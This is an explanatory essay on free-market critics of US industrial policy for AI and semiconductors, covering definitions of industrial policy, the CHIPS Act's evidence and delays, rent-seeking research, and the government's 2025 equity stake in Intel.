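# Free-market critics of US industrial policy for AI and technology

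## The critics and what they count as industrial policy

Industrial policy is government action meant to shift production towards chosen industries or firms. Americans have argued about it since 1791, when Alexander Hamilton proposed tariffs and subsidies to build up manufacturing and Thomas Jefferson's allies resisted. The argument returned in the 1980s, when Japanese electronics firms seemed about to overtake American ones, and has now returned over China. The United States began raising tariffs on metals and other goods in 2018. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act (the CHIPS Act), which subsidises domestic semiconductor manufacturing. The second Trump administration has gone further and taken part-ownership of companies. Scott Lincicome, one of the policy's main critics, counted permanent equity stakes in twelve private firms by February 2026, the largest in Intel (*The Conspicuous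 Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*, 2026).

A small group of analysts at free-market research institutes opposes nearly all US industrial policy for AI and technology. They hold that officials cannot know enough to pick the right technologies, that well-connected firms end up steering the money, and that the United States leads in computing and AI because it mostly let people build things without asking permission. How strong these claims look depends partly on what counts as industrial policy, and the critics do not fully agree on that.

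### The critics and their opponents

Lincicome, a former trade lawyer, runs the trade policy centre at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. *Questioning Industrial Policy* (Lincicome and Zhu, 2021) is the fullest statement of his case. It reviews decades of American programmes, from memory chips to "clean coal", and finds little to recommend them. His recent work is mostly about government ownership. *American Free Enterprise Is Under Attack* (Lincicome, 2026) introduces a Cato project that includes a running tally of federal holdings in private companies.

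Adam Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and is now at the R Street Institute, whose stated mission is to promote free markets and "limited, effective government". His signature idea is permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try new technologies without prior approval and that society should deal with harms as they appear. The main text on industrial policy is *Does the United States Need a More Targeted Industrial Policy* (Thierer and Haaland 2021).

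Veronique de Rugy, also at Mercatus, studies who gets the money. Lincicome and Zhu draw on her work on Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that collapsed after receiving federal backing, and on the energy loan programme behind it. She calculates that nearly 90% of that programme's guarantees went to projects with large, politically connected backers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian advocacy group, takes the hardest line of the four. Its *When Washington Buys Intel, It Owns You Too* treats the Intel stake as part of a long drift towards subsidies and public-private partnerships.

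American Compass, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation are on the other side of the debate. Together with the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation, they published *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025). They want Washington to combine public investment, regulatory reform and private capital to rebuild American industry, because they believe a country that invents things but makes them elsewhere risks losing its lead in both invention and manufacturing. Their proposals include twenty independent research labs funded by federal block grants, new financing for critical industries and a rewrite of environmental review rules. The critics object mainly to the public investment and accept much of the regulatory reform.

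### Two ways of drawing the line

Lincicome and Zhu complain that supporters of industrial policy rarely define the term. Their own definition relies on the historian Ellis Hawley, who argued in 1986 that scattered help for an industry is not an industrial policy unless the government also has some planning mechanism that ties the help to national goals. They draw four conditions from Hawley and later writers.

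- The policy concerns manufacturing, to the exclusion of services and agriculture.
- It gives targeted support, such as tariffs or subsidies, to particular firms or industries.
- It follows a plan to fix a market failure (a case in which private decisions leave out a cost or benefit to others) and so to reach specific, measurable commercial results that are better than the market's.
- Those results must come about within national borders.

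The third condition is about what the government set out to do. A programme that aimed to beat the market and flopped still counts.

Under this definition, a cut in the corporate tax rate is not industrial policy because it helps every industry and so fails the second condition. Basic research is excluded because it has no commercial target. Lincicome and Zhu also exclude defence procurement, for three reasons they borrow from the economists Richard Nelson and Richard Langlois: the government is the only customer and knows what it needs, the public accepts the mission as legitimate, and any commercial benefit is a by-product. In climate policy, they count subsidies for American solar-panel makers as industrial policy but not a carbon tax, because the tax leaves open who cuts emissions and how.

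Thierer and Haaland start from the same passage in Hawley but build a scale. At one end are targeted measures, which favour particular firms or industries: cash subsidies, special tax relief, gifts of land, "regulatory dispensations" and, at the extreme, nationalisation. At the other end are general measures open to everyone, such as low and simple taxes, free trade, liberal immigration and secure property rights. Mixed strategies fall in between. Thierer and Haaland want to separate industrial policy from science policy and from economic policy at large, and they treat broad research funding as the general alternative to targeting. But the scale ranks measures without settling which ones count as industrial policy, and defence is hard to place on it. Thierer and Haaland call defence spending probably the most critical component of American industrial policy in the wide sense, while Lincicome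 and Zhu leave out defence procurement altogether.

### Five measures

Both papers predate the CHIPS Act, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from the two texts.

| Measure | Lincicome and Zhu | Thierer and Haaland |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grant for a factory | Meets all four conditions | Targeted |
| Government equity stake in a chipmaker | Meets all four if the aim is more domestic output | Targeted, towards the nationalisation end |
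| Federal grant for basic AI research | Fails: no manufacturing, no commercial plan | General, less so as the work becomes more applied |
| Faster permits for data centres | Fails: no manufacturing | General if every builder benefits, targeted if only data centres do |
| Public fund owning half of each leading AI company | Fails: no manufacturing, no production goal | Targeted, towards the nationalisation end |

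Grants clearly count as industrial policy, but the classification of equity stakes is disputed. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats them as a shift within industrial policy. Lincicome calls them "state corporatism" and sets them apart, because a subsidy keeps the government at arm's length while a shareholding gives it a lasting interest in one company's daily business and share price. He has a point about the difference, but if state corporatism really has no American precedent, the long record of disappointing grants and tariffs is weaker evidence against it.

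The critics favour deregulation, and Thierer and Haaland list "streamlined permitting" among the general reforms that governments neglect. But the critics also count selective regulatory favours as targeting. The Playbook, as described in the Washington Examiner's *A Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook for the US* (2025), proposes special zones on federal land for AI computing. These zones would be exempt from slow environmental reviews, and their transformers and gas turbines would be moved to the front of the queue. By the critics' own standard, this is a targeted measure even though it removes red tape. Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society, similarly interprets the Trump administration's support for data centres as industrial policy for AI rather than deregulation.

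The public fund, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026, is the oddest case. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, paid in stock, that would give the government half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. Sanders wants to share out the profits and give the public a veto over harmful developments. The bill includes no plan to make the industry produce more than the market would, so it fails Lincicome and Zhu's third condition as well as their first. The Cato Institute (2026) still warned that both the bill and President Trump's vaguer talk of public stakes in AI firms could turn AI policy into "a vehicle for state control".

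The older Cato definition excludes the policy in three of the five cases, and the manufacturing condition alone is enough to exclude it. That condition would also exclude most policy for AI software. Lincicome and Zhu say that advocates and critics have settled on their four features, but two months later Thierer and Haaland, who are on the same side of the debate, published a paper that applied the term to AI throughout. In a January 2025 interview with Truth on the Market, a law and economics site, Lincicome still defined industrial policy as intervention to correct perceived failures "in the manufacturing sector". Thierer and Haaland's version is more useful for an argument about AI.

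### Does the definition decide the argument?

Supporters of industrial policy can object that leaving out basic research and defence also leaves out most of the American successes. The Playbook credits joint work by the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with computer-controlled machine tools and computer-aided design, which Lincicome and Zhu's definition would exclude. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whom Thierer and Haaland quote in a note, thinks the United States has for years had an industrial policy that it calls the Defense Department.

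The critics answer that, under a loose definition, the state gets credit for every technology it had any part in. Lincicome and Zhu list technologies they have seen credited this way, including the internet, the smartphone, artificial intelligence, hybrid corn and lactose-free milk. Their best example is the multi-touch screen. Its inventors at the University of Delaware had money from the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency for basic research on a different subject, and they built the screen to help with that work. Bell Labs was developing something similar without public funds. It is a stretch to call this a policy for making smartphones. Thierer and Haaland also cite the economist Deirdre McCloskey and the political scientist Alberto Mingardi, who argue that public spending has grown so much since 1900 that it would be strange if none of it had paid for something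 technologically useful.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the government invented the iPhone, but the critics don't hold failures to the same standard. Lincicome and Zhu discuss the Apollo moon programme in their section on what industrial policy is not, yet a shorter Cato Institute essay from the same year lists the Space Shuttle among six federal industrial policy programmes, none of them truly successful. That distinction is defensible, since the Shuttle was supposed to launch satellites for paying customers and Apollo had no customers. It is harder to defend Lincicome and Zhu's use of two clean-coal projects, FutureGen in Illinois and a plant at Kemper in Mississippi, as examples of failed industrial policy. Both were power-station projects, and generating electricity is not manufacturing in the usual sense.

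Lincicome and Zhu deny that Operation Warp Speed, the federal Covid vaccine programme of 2020, was an industrial policy success. They base their case on Pfizer, which refused research money from the government and sold it finished doses. They acknowledge that Moderna received more government support. Pfizer's success shows that a company could produce a vaccine without that support, but not how much the support helped Moderna.

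The narrow usage of "industrial policy" seems right for asking whether officials can plan an industry, because nobody planned the smartphone. But it leaves out most of the evidence on whether federal money helped American technology.

The critics' main arguments depend on the definition of industrial policy to different degrees. The knowledge problem, Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather the facts dispersed among millions of people, applies whenever officials choose between firms or technologies, whether the product is a chip or a language model. The argument about rent-seeking, the effort firms spend on winning privileges from government instead of producing something of value, applies in much the same way, because lobbyists go where officials have discretion. Both arguments therefore need the distinction between targeted and general measures, but neither requires limiting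 industrial policy to manufacturing. The historical claims depend more on the definition. Anyone who says that American industrial policy has mostly failed, or that American leadership in AI owes little to it, is excluding the military network that preceded the internet and decades of federal grants to computer scientists.

### Where the critics differ

All of them oppose government ownership. In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, Thierer called the idea "a recipe for cronyism", and Thierer and Haaland had already called full nationalisation of a sector the worst form of industrial policy. They differ on milder measures. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects to all subsidies and partnerships, while the Cato Institute essay concedes that not every American effort has ended in disaster.

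Thierer and Haaland are the critics most willing to compromise. They expect some targeting to continue despite their objections, and would prefer prizes to other forms of it. In a prize competition, the government sets a goal and a measure of success, anyone may enter, and only a winner gets paid, so officials do not have to guess which team or design will work. Thierer and Haaland's modern example is a race for driverless cars run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Nobody won the $1 million prize in 2004, but a Stanford team won $2 million the next year, and many of the people involved went on to work on driverless cars at leading firms. Officials still had to decide that driverless cars were worth a prize, so prizes reduce the knowledge problem but do not eliminate it. Thierer and Haaland also prefer research tax credits to direct grants, and broad tax cuts to either.

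Lincicome told Truth on the Market that even free traders like himself accept an exception for national security. He said the United States should not buy its tanks and planes from Chinese manufacturers, and may need a domestic supply of critical defence goods. He wants the exception kept narrow because it has been abused, and his examples include tariffs on steel from NATO allies, sugar quotas and a senator's warning about Chinese garlic. Advanced chips are a borderline case because they go into phones and cars as well as weapons. Thierer and Haaland agreed in 2021 that the country had to stay competitive in semiconductors for military reasons, but they thought it might well do so with little or no subsidy.

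## The knowledge problem and the CHIPS Act

Hayek set out the knowledge problem in "The Use of Knowledge in Society", an essay of 1945, when economists were arguing over whether socialist planners could run an economy as well as markets do. Lincicome and Zhu apply it to a much smaller ambition, getting more of one product made at home. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Using resources well depends on facts about costs, skills and demand. These facts are scattered among millions of people and change all the time.
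2. Prices, profits and losses convey what matters in those facts to people who could never collect them.
3. Officials cannot collect the facts either, and they lack the feedback that profits and losses give an investor.
4. So when officials choose firms or technologies, their choices will on average do worse than investors' choices.

Hayek used the example of tin. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, starting with those who can most easily switch to something else. Hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. A ministry that wanted the same result would have to find out which manufacturers could switch most easily.

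Lincicome and Zhu stress that a government designs a programme around the facts of one year but spends the money in another. In March 2020 the Trump administration used emergency powers to push manufacturers into making ventilators for Covid patients. By the summer doctors had decided that ventilators mattered less than they had thought, but the government's orders remained in place and the machines piled up in a reserve.

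Free-market critics quote *The Technology Pork Barrel*, a 1991 book by Linda Cohen and colleagues, on the feedback public programmes receive. Cohen and her colleagues were sympathetic to industrial policy. A company can judge its research by sales, costs and profits, but they wrote that the final test of a public programme is its "ability to generate more political support than opposition".

The argument also assumes that officials and investors want the same thing. That is doubtful for chips, because the government wants a supply that would survive a war, while investors mostly want a return.

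### Memory chips and the Fifth Generation

In the 1980s Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in DRAM, the standard type of memory chip. US officials thought DRAM was central to national security and technological leadership, and they expected trade restrictions to draw new American producers into the market, but Lincicome and Zhu report that none entered. American firms were leaving memory because they correctly saw a better future in advanced processors, specialty chips and design. Intel gave up DRAM in 1985 and went on to dominate processors.

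This is good evidence that officials misread the market of the 1980s, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to care about memory. AI has since made memory scarce, and about a fifth of the CHIPS Act's factory grants by January 2025 were for advanced memory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). However, a shortage forty years away was not a good reason to focus on memory in 1986.

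The critics' other example is Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, an early state investment in AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which many Americans then regarded as a model planner, ran it from 1982 to 1992 at a cost of about $400 million. Researchers built working prototypes of specialized machines designed to draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts. But ordinary computers became faster and cheaper, and almost no one bought the specialized machines. The AI systems that eventually succeeded learn from data instead of relying on hand-written rules.

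Private investors made much the same mistake. In the 1980s they financed American companies that sold rule-based "expert systems" and specialized computers to run them, and that market collapsed late in the decade. The ministry's project ran for its full ten years. The episode suggests that officials were slower to stop than investors, but it doesn't show that they had worse foresight. Two failures picked by critics also cannot establish how well officials do on average.

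### What the CHIPS Act offers

The CHIPS Act is a much bigger test. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. Companies that build chip factories can also claim a tax credit, originally 25% of their investment and now 35%, if they start construction by the end of 2026. Hufbauer and Hogan's *Industrial policy through the CHIPS and Science Act* puts the whole subsidy budget, credits included, at close to $200 billion, so the credit may well cost more than the grants.

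Any qualifying builder can claim the tax credit, but the Commerce Department chooses who gets a grant. Grant recipients must avoid certain dealings with China for ten years and normally receive money only as they reach agreed construction and production milestones. By July 2026 Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress, *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). The latest recipients include a rare-earth mine and a metal refinery. Commerce has also cancelled $7.8 billion in awards for research, the part of the law closest to the general measures that critics prefer.

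Officials knew that a company understands its own prospects better than the government does, and that it can get a larger grant by forecasting low profits. For 27 of the first 40 projects, Commerce therefore negotiated a clause requiring the company to hand over part of the excess if it earned far more than it had forecast. According to GAO, the clause was meant to encourage honest forecasts, not to raise revenue. It is a sensible partial remedy, though Commerce has since removed it from two projects.

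### Would the companies have built anyway?

The White House credited the CHIPS Act, which became law in August 2022, for big chip projects. In testimony to Congress in June 2024, which the Cato Institute published, Lincicome showed that companies had announced many of these projects months or years before the law. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its move to Arizona in 2020, and Samsung announced a factory in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021.

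His evidence is about additionality, the share of a subsidised investment that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose the government grants $10 billion towards $50 billion of factories. If 20% of the investment depended on the grant, the grant produced $10 billion of extra investment, at a public cost of $1 per extra dollar. If 80% depended on it, the extra investment is $40 billion, at 25 cents per extra dollar. The 35% tax credit on the full $50 billion adds $17.5 billion to the public cost, which raises the cost per extra dollar to $2.75 if 20% of the investment depended on the subsidies and about 69 cents if 80% did.

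Companies could see the CHIPS Act coming, so announcements made before it passed do not show how much investment would have happened without it. Senators introduced a $52 billion chip bill in June 2020, and the Senate passed a version 68 to 32 a year later. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, announced a new factory in Malta, New York, in July 2021. Local media reported the following January that it was waiting for the law before submitting construction plans. Lincicome accepts that some companies acted in anticipation but thinks most probably did not, because passage was uncertain until the end.

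Some investments do seem to have depended on the subsidy, including two that Lincicome cites as signs of a troubled programme. SkyWater, a small chipmaker, cancelled a $1.8 billion project in Indiana after failing to get CHIPS money, and Applied Materials scaled back a $4 billion research centre for similar reasons.

The most careful independent estimate of the law's effects concerns jobs. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) compares 149 counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech employers but no chip facilities. A gap that opened between the two groups once the law was expected measures its effect, if they would otherwise have followed the same trend. The paper finds about 110 extra chip jobs per county, or roughly 16,000 nationally. A narrower comparison, between counties with fabrication plants and counties with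 only other kinds of chip facility, gives about 15,000. The paper also estimates 15,000 to 30,000 additional jobs in related work, mostly construction.

Nearly all of this hiring took place between June 2021 and August 2022, before the law existed. Erten and colleagues think companies were hiring in anticipation of it, and they note that chip companies' shares jumped the day after Senator Chuck Schumer filed the law's predecessor in May 2021. If they are right, the dates Lincicome cites are weak evidence for his argument.

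Two economists who commented on the paper were less sure. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich pointed out that the comparison counties had almost no chip workers, so the method measures little more than the average rise in the chip counties. German employment in the industry followed a similar path once he removed jumps caused by reclassification, which suggests that worldwide demand explains some of the hiring. Pinelopi Goldberg observed that the national gain had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025, after layoffs at Intel.

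Eric Verhoogen, a co-author of the paper, told Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that companies "aren't simply getting money to do something they would've done anyway". That seems too strong. The study compares counties, not companies, so it cannot compare firms that received grants with similar firms that did not. It still found a rise in jobs, though a smaller one, when it compared counties whose chip facilities later won grants with counties whose facilities did not. Job counts also do not show what share of the factory spending depended on the law.

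Mike Schmidt, who ran the CHIPS office under President Biden, makes the more modest claim in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026) that a worldwide boom in chip factory construction was inevitable once AI took off, and that the law mainly affected where the factories went. He is not a neutral source, but his view fits the evidence better than either extreme.

The Trump administration has tried to get more investment per dollar of grant. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that grants worth 4% or less of a project seemed "more appropriate". TSMC and Micron, the American memory maker, have since got below that level by promising to spend more. But a company that will spend far more for much the same grant may not have needed it, so the public may not be getting the better bargain that the lower percentage suggests.

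### The factories in 2026

Lincicome also told Congress that the projects were running late, costing too much and carrying conditions unrelated to chips. Dates collected by the Congressional Research Service and others confirm the delays.

| Factory | Original date | Latest date | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first) | 2024 | In production | Too few workers able to install equipment |
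| TSMC, Arizona (second) | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Uncertainty over the grant; AI demand then brought it forward from 2028 |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025, set in late 2023 | Reportedly, the wait for the grant |
| Intel, Ohio | 2025 | 2030 | Market demand |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Labour and supply shortages, environmental review |

The Congressional Research Service gives no newer date for Samsung, which had announced no change to its $37 billion plan by July 2026. Micron started its New York project in January 2026 and has since faced legal challenges over the project's environmental effects. The programme itself caused some of the delay, as Commerce did not announce its first final award until September 2024, more than two years after the law passed.

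TSMC has done much better in Arizona than the critics expected. In July, Chen (2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*) reported that the first factory was increasing production and contributing to profits. The company broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*), and its total American commitment has reached $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Lincicome had cited reports that making chips there cost TSMC at least 50% more than in Taiwan, but any extra cost has not stopped the expansion.

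The conditions were mostly social. The Biden administration asked applicants for childcare plans, diversity measures and locally prevailing wages for construction workers. Chodorow-Reich thinks such requirements probably contributed to the delays. Under Trump, the Commerce Department has amended the workforce terms of nine companies' agreements, including by removing childcare requirements.

Paying companies by milestone gives officials some of the feedback that critics say they lack, and it seems to be working for most companies. By April 2026, eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all by the contractual deadline. Intel is the exception. When the government took shares in the company in August 2025, it dropped Intel's remaining milestones and declared all six projects complete, on the grounds that Intel had already spent enough. Intel has received $7.9 billion, about 60% of what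 Commerce had paid out by April, and its Ohio factory is still four years away. The critics' best evidence from the Act is that the company with the largest grant no longer has to finish any particular factory to keep the money.

Neither supporters nor critics of the CHIPS Act forecast the chip market well. Todd Fisher, the CHIPS office's former investment chief, told ChinaTalk that his team had expected annual chip sales to reach $1 trillion by perhaps 2030, and that they would now do so in 2026. ChatGPT did not exist when the law passed. Lincicome warned in 2024 of signs that the global chip market was becoming saturated, but in March 2026 global sales were 79% higher than a year earlier. The new factories now look like a good investment for a reason their backers did not have in mind, which is poor evidence of official foresight. It also counts against the view that public investments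 pay off only when officials foresee the market.

### Is this what Hayek meant?

Hayek was arguing against planning a whole economy. Lincicome and Zhu themselves use his words, "one authority for the whole economic system", to describe the alternative to markets. Under the CHIPS Act, by contrast, chipmakers still choose their designs and customers and put up most of the money. Samsung's grant, for example, was about 13% of its planned investment. Officials also backed TSMC when it already led the market, which took far less knowledge than predicting the next technology would have.

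The argument still applies to the choices that officials did make. Fisher said that grants let his office tell companies to build another factory or bring a particular technology to the United States, whereas with a tax credit "companies are going to do what they're going to do". A follower of Hayek would see that as an advantage of the credit. Schmidt would also make simple tax credits the default, because discretion invites political abuse. Erten and colleagues add that investors bear more of the cost of over-optimistic forecasts under a credit, but that credits have no fixed budget and do little for new firms with no taxable income.

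Supporters of industrial policy also point out that private investors back plenty of failures. The critics can accept this, since they claim that investors who lose their own money stop sooner than governments do. The chip data contain a hint of this. Discussing the jobs paper, the economist John Haltiwanger noted that much of the rise in employment came from fewer closures and job cuts, and wondered whether the Act was keeping businesses open that would otherwise have shut.

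### The price of depending on Taiwan

The most serious objection is that chip prices leave out the risk of losing Taiwan's supply. A phone company that buys the cheapest advanced chips saves money every year. If a war or blockade cut off the supply, the company would bear some of the loss, but much of it would fall on other industries, the public and the armed forces. Taiwanese chips are therefore too cheap from a national point of view, and companies profit from depending on them. This market failure undermines the claim that prices convey everything that matters.

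Derek Scissors (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, makes this case in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* He accepts that industrial policy brings waste, corruption and distorted markets, and that officials' priorities will eventually be wrong. But he argues that lower vulnerability can outweigh these harms. In 2022 the United States had no factory that could make the most advanced chips. Without TSMC, the country would have had to hope that Samsung and others moved quickly and put American customers first.

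Scissors also doubts that companies protect themselves. When China restricted exports of the magnets that carmakers need, some American car companies considered moving production to China, which would have made them more dependent on Chinese supply.

He thinks the case holds only where there is large and lasting domestic demand, experienced firms with capital to spend, enough skilled workers, looser land-use rules and existing American technology. He would expand the CHIPS programme, but with less money than the first time, and he wants policymakers to state at the outset whether any such policy will end. His claim that the Act was "unambiguously successful" in raising private investment is less well supported. Construction spending on computer and electronics factories rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion, but this alone does not show how much of the increase the Act caused.

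The security argument provides a good reason to intervene, but officials still face the knowledge problem when they decide how much to spend. They have to judge, without market prices to guide them, how likely a war over Taiwan is, how much American factories would help, and what that protection is worth.

The critics accept a national-security exception if it stays narrow. Lincicome doubts that chip subsidies improve security much. In his testimony for the Cato Institute, he cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the building boom would raise the American share of world chip production only from 12% in 2020 to 14% in 2032, largely because other governments are subsidising too. He added that TSMC and Samsung intended to keep their newest technology at home. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, and the company was preparing to make more advanced 2-nanometre chips in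 Taiwan.

The 14% figure covers all chips, but the worry about Taiwan is mainly about advanced ones. American Compass' *Chipping Away* cites a forecast from the Semiconductor Industry Association, written with the same consulting group, that the American share of advanced logic chips (the kind that do the computing) will rise from zero to 28% by 2032. The association is the industry's lobby and has an interest in a high number, but the share of advanced chips is the more relevant measure. Lincicome's point about the newest technology is stronger. TSMC's second Arizona factory will not make 3-nanometre chips in volume until 2027, and TSMC was already making them in Taiwan in 2024.

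Lincicome would strengthen the chip supply in other ways, by removing tariffs on building materials and factory inputs, admitting more skilled immigrants, speeding up permits, improving the tax treatment of investment and treating close allies as part of the American industrial base. Scissors agrees about permits and allies, and does not want the United States to make all its own chips, but they disagree about whether Washington should also offer subsidies. Relying on allies would not avoid subsidies, though, because allies offer them too. By Lincicome's own count, governments, including those of Japan, South Korea and the European Union, had offered more than $300 billion since the CHIPS Act to attract or keep chip factories.

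## Rent-seeking and the government's stake in Intel

The knowledge problem would remain even if every official were honest and impartial. Public choice theory drops that assumption and studies politicians, officials and lobbies as people who pursue their own interests. Its account of subsidies owes much to the economist Mancur Olson, who explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Applied to industrial policy, the argument is roughly this:

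1. A subsidy is worth a great deal to a few firms and costs everyone else very little.
2. The firms therefore lobby for it, and almost nobody finds it worth the trouble to lobby against it.
3. Officials who can choose between firms tend to favour those that offer money, votes or good publicity.
4. The firms that benefit defend the programme, so it can survive even if it fails.

The $8.9 billion that the government put into Intel in August 2025 was about $26 per American, too little for anyone to lobby over. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief executive when the CHIPS Act was being written, had much more at stake, and Lincicome describes him as one of the most prominent voices shaping the law. Gelsinger left Intel in December 2024 and became executive chairman of xLight, a start-up that has since received a $150 million government investment under the same law. This fits the theory of rent-seeking,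 but the people who know most about making chips will usually also have the most to gain from a chip subsidy.

### The 2009 stimulus and Solyndra

The best evidence for the third step comes from the $787 billion stimulus of 2009. In *Political Connections, Allocation of Stimulus Spending, and the Jobs Multiplier* (2024), Choi, Penciakova and Saffie matched firms' donations to state politicians with the grants the firms later won. Well-run firms might both donate more and win more grants, so they looked at very close elections, where the winner is almost a matter of chance. Firms that had backed more of the narrow winners were 23% more likely to get grants than firms that had backed more of the narrow losers. The advantage was greater for firms among their candidate's biggest donors, which suggests that some politicians were returning favours.

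The connections also reduced the stimulus's effect on jobs. The stimulus created or saved about 27 jobs per $1 million on average, but about nine fewer when the share going to connected firms was ten percentage points higher. In the economists' model, this happens because connected firms charge higher markups.

Earlier versions of the paper reported stronger results. The first version (2021) put the advantage at 64% and found that grants routed through connected firms created no state-level jobs. Choi and colleagues lowered the 64% to 38% in a revision that July. The direction of the result has stayed the same in every revision.

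The study also offers little direct evidence about chips. The grants averaged $385,000, state governments chose most of the recipients, and much of the work was ordinary construction such as highways, which the Cato Institute's definition of industrial policy excludes. It does show what can happen when officials with wide discretion are in a hurry.

Veronique de Rugy's work on energy loan guarantees addresses the fourth step, how programmes survive. Under a guarantee, the government promises to repay a company's loan if the company cannot. de Rugy (2012), in *de Rugy Testimony*, told Congress that most of the cost surfaces only years later and hardly appears in the current budget, so politicians can hand out billions at little visible cost. Solyndra was an exception because it went bankrupt in 2011, soon after the Energy Department guaranteed $538 million of its loans. In the Mercatus Center's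 *Green Energy Loans*, she also compared the programme with its stated aim of helping start-ups and companies that struggle to raise capital. Most of the guarantees went to projects with large, well-connected backers, so many of those projects could probably have found the money elsewhere.

Her figures do not show that connections won the guarantees, because big energy companies have experience building power plants as well as lobbyists. Nobody has compared lucky and unlucky applicants for the guarantees, as Choi and colleagues did for stimulus grants.

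### The deal of August 2025

By the summer of 2025, Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its $7.9 billion CHIPS grant. President Trump then threatened to withhold the rest of the grant and urged Intel's board to fire its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. He accused Tan of being compromised by China, an accusation Lincicome calls baseless. After a meeting in the Oval Office, Trump dropped his attacks and Intel agreed to give the government 9.9% of its shares.

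The government paid with money it had already promised: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to produce chips for the military. It received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each when the market price was $24.80, a total discount of about $1.9 billion.

That figure may understate what Intel's other shareholders gave up. It counts the $8.9 billion as new money, but Intel would have received it anyway if it had met the conditions attached. In that case, shareholders gave up stock worth $10.7 billion in return for easier conditions and an end to the president's attacks. Taxpayers got shares for money that would otherwise have bought them no ownership.

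The government also holds a five-year option to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the option only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. If Intel had sold the foundries at the August 2025 share price, the option would have cost its other shareholders about $1 billion. At the price of early December 2026, it would cost them nearly $9 billion, so the penalty for selling grows as Intel's share price rises. Lincicome is right that this puts political pressure on a business decision. But it may be the most sensible clause in the deal if the subsidy was meant to keep an American maker of advanced chips in case Taiwan's supply fails.

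On paper, the stake is mostly passive. The government has no board seat and normally has to vote with the board. But Intel warned investors that the stake might limit transactions that would benefit them, and that the government could vote as it wished if Intel tried to change their relationship.

### Lincicome's forecast and the share price

Within days, Lincicome wrote in The Dispatch's *Intel Again, Unfortunately* that he saw little reason to think the stake would revive Intel. He expected officials to push customers towards the company, investors to favour it for political reasons, and foreign governments to treat it as an arm of the American state.

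| Date | Intel share price | Value of the government's shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, government's price | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| August 2025, market price | $24.80 | $10.7 billion |
| Highest price in the year to December 2026 | $142.35 | $61.7 billion |
| 24 September 2026 | $127.39 | $55.2 billion |
| 27 October 2026 | $93.74 | $40.6 billion |
| 2 December 2026, early trading | $59.68 | $25.9 billion |

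Intel's shares rose more than sixfold in ten months, fell almost 40% between June and August 2026, recovered by September and then fell again. At the December price reported in *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (Moadel, 2026), the government still has a paper gain of $17 billion.

A rising share price is a poor test of the forecast, because Lincicome had also predicted that investors would buy Intel for political reasons. Intel's business results are a better test, and on those he was too pessimistic. Moadel reports that revenue from data centres and AI reached $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 78% in a year. Intel's custom chip business now brings in more than $5 billion a year, up from $200 million when Tan took over. But the government's stake may have had little to do with this growth. Tan became chief executive before the deal, and demand for servers is so strong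 that Intel expects to have almost no server chips in stock by early 2027. The foundries, which the government most wanted to protect, were still losing money in August.

Lincicome's forecast about customers was more accurate. Lincicome (2026), *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, cites reports that Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed Apple's Tim Cook to have Intel make Apple's chips while Cook was seeking a tariff exemption. Apple got the exemption. Ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel that reportedly surprised Intel's executives and was still unconfirmed in August 2026. Nvidia and SpaceX have also announced partnerships with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure. If those reports are right, part of the taxpayers' gain came at the expense of other American companies. Tahra Hoops of Chamber of Progress, a technology think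 tank, called such pressure "a shadow tax on non-Intel choices" in a passage that The Dispatch quoted.

Some of the feared damage has not appeared. In 2025 TSMC was reportedly considering returning its CHIPS money to avoid a similar deal, but it has since greatly expanded its Arizona plans.

### Is the gain real?

Lincicome argues that the taxpayers' profit is an illusion because the government has not sold its shares and probably never will, since private investors would flee if it did. Unrealised gains still have value, but they can disappear quickly. The stake lost more than half its value between late September and early December. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his demand that Congress force the government to sell, because if a sale would scare off investors, it would destroy some of the gain. He could reply that getting the government out is worth that loss.

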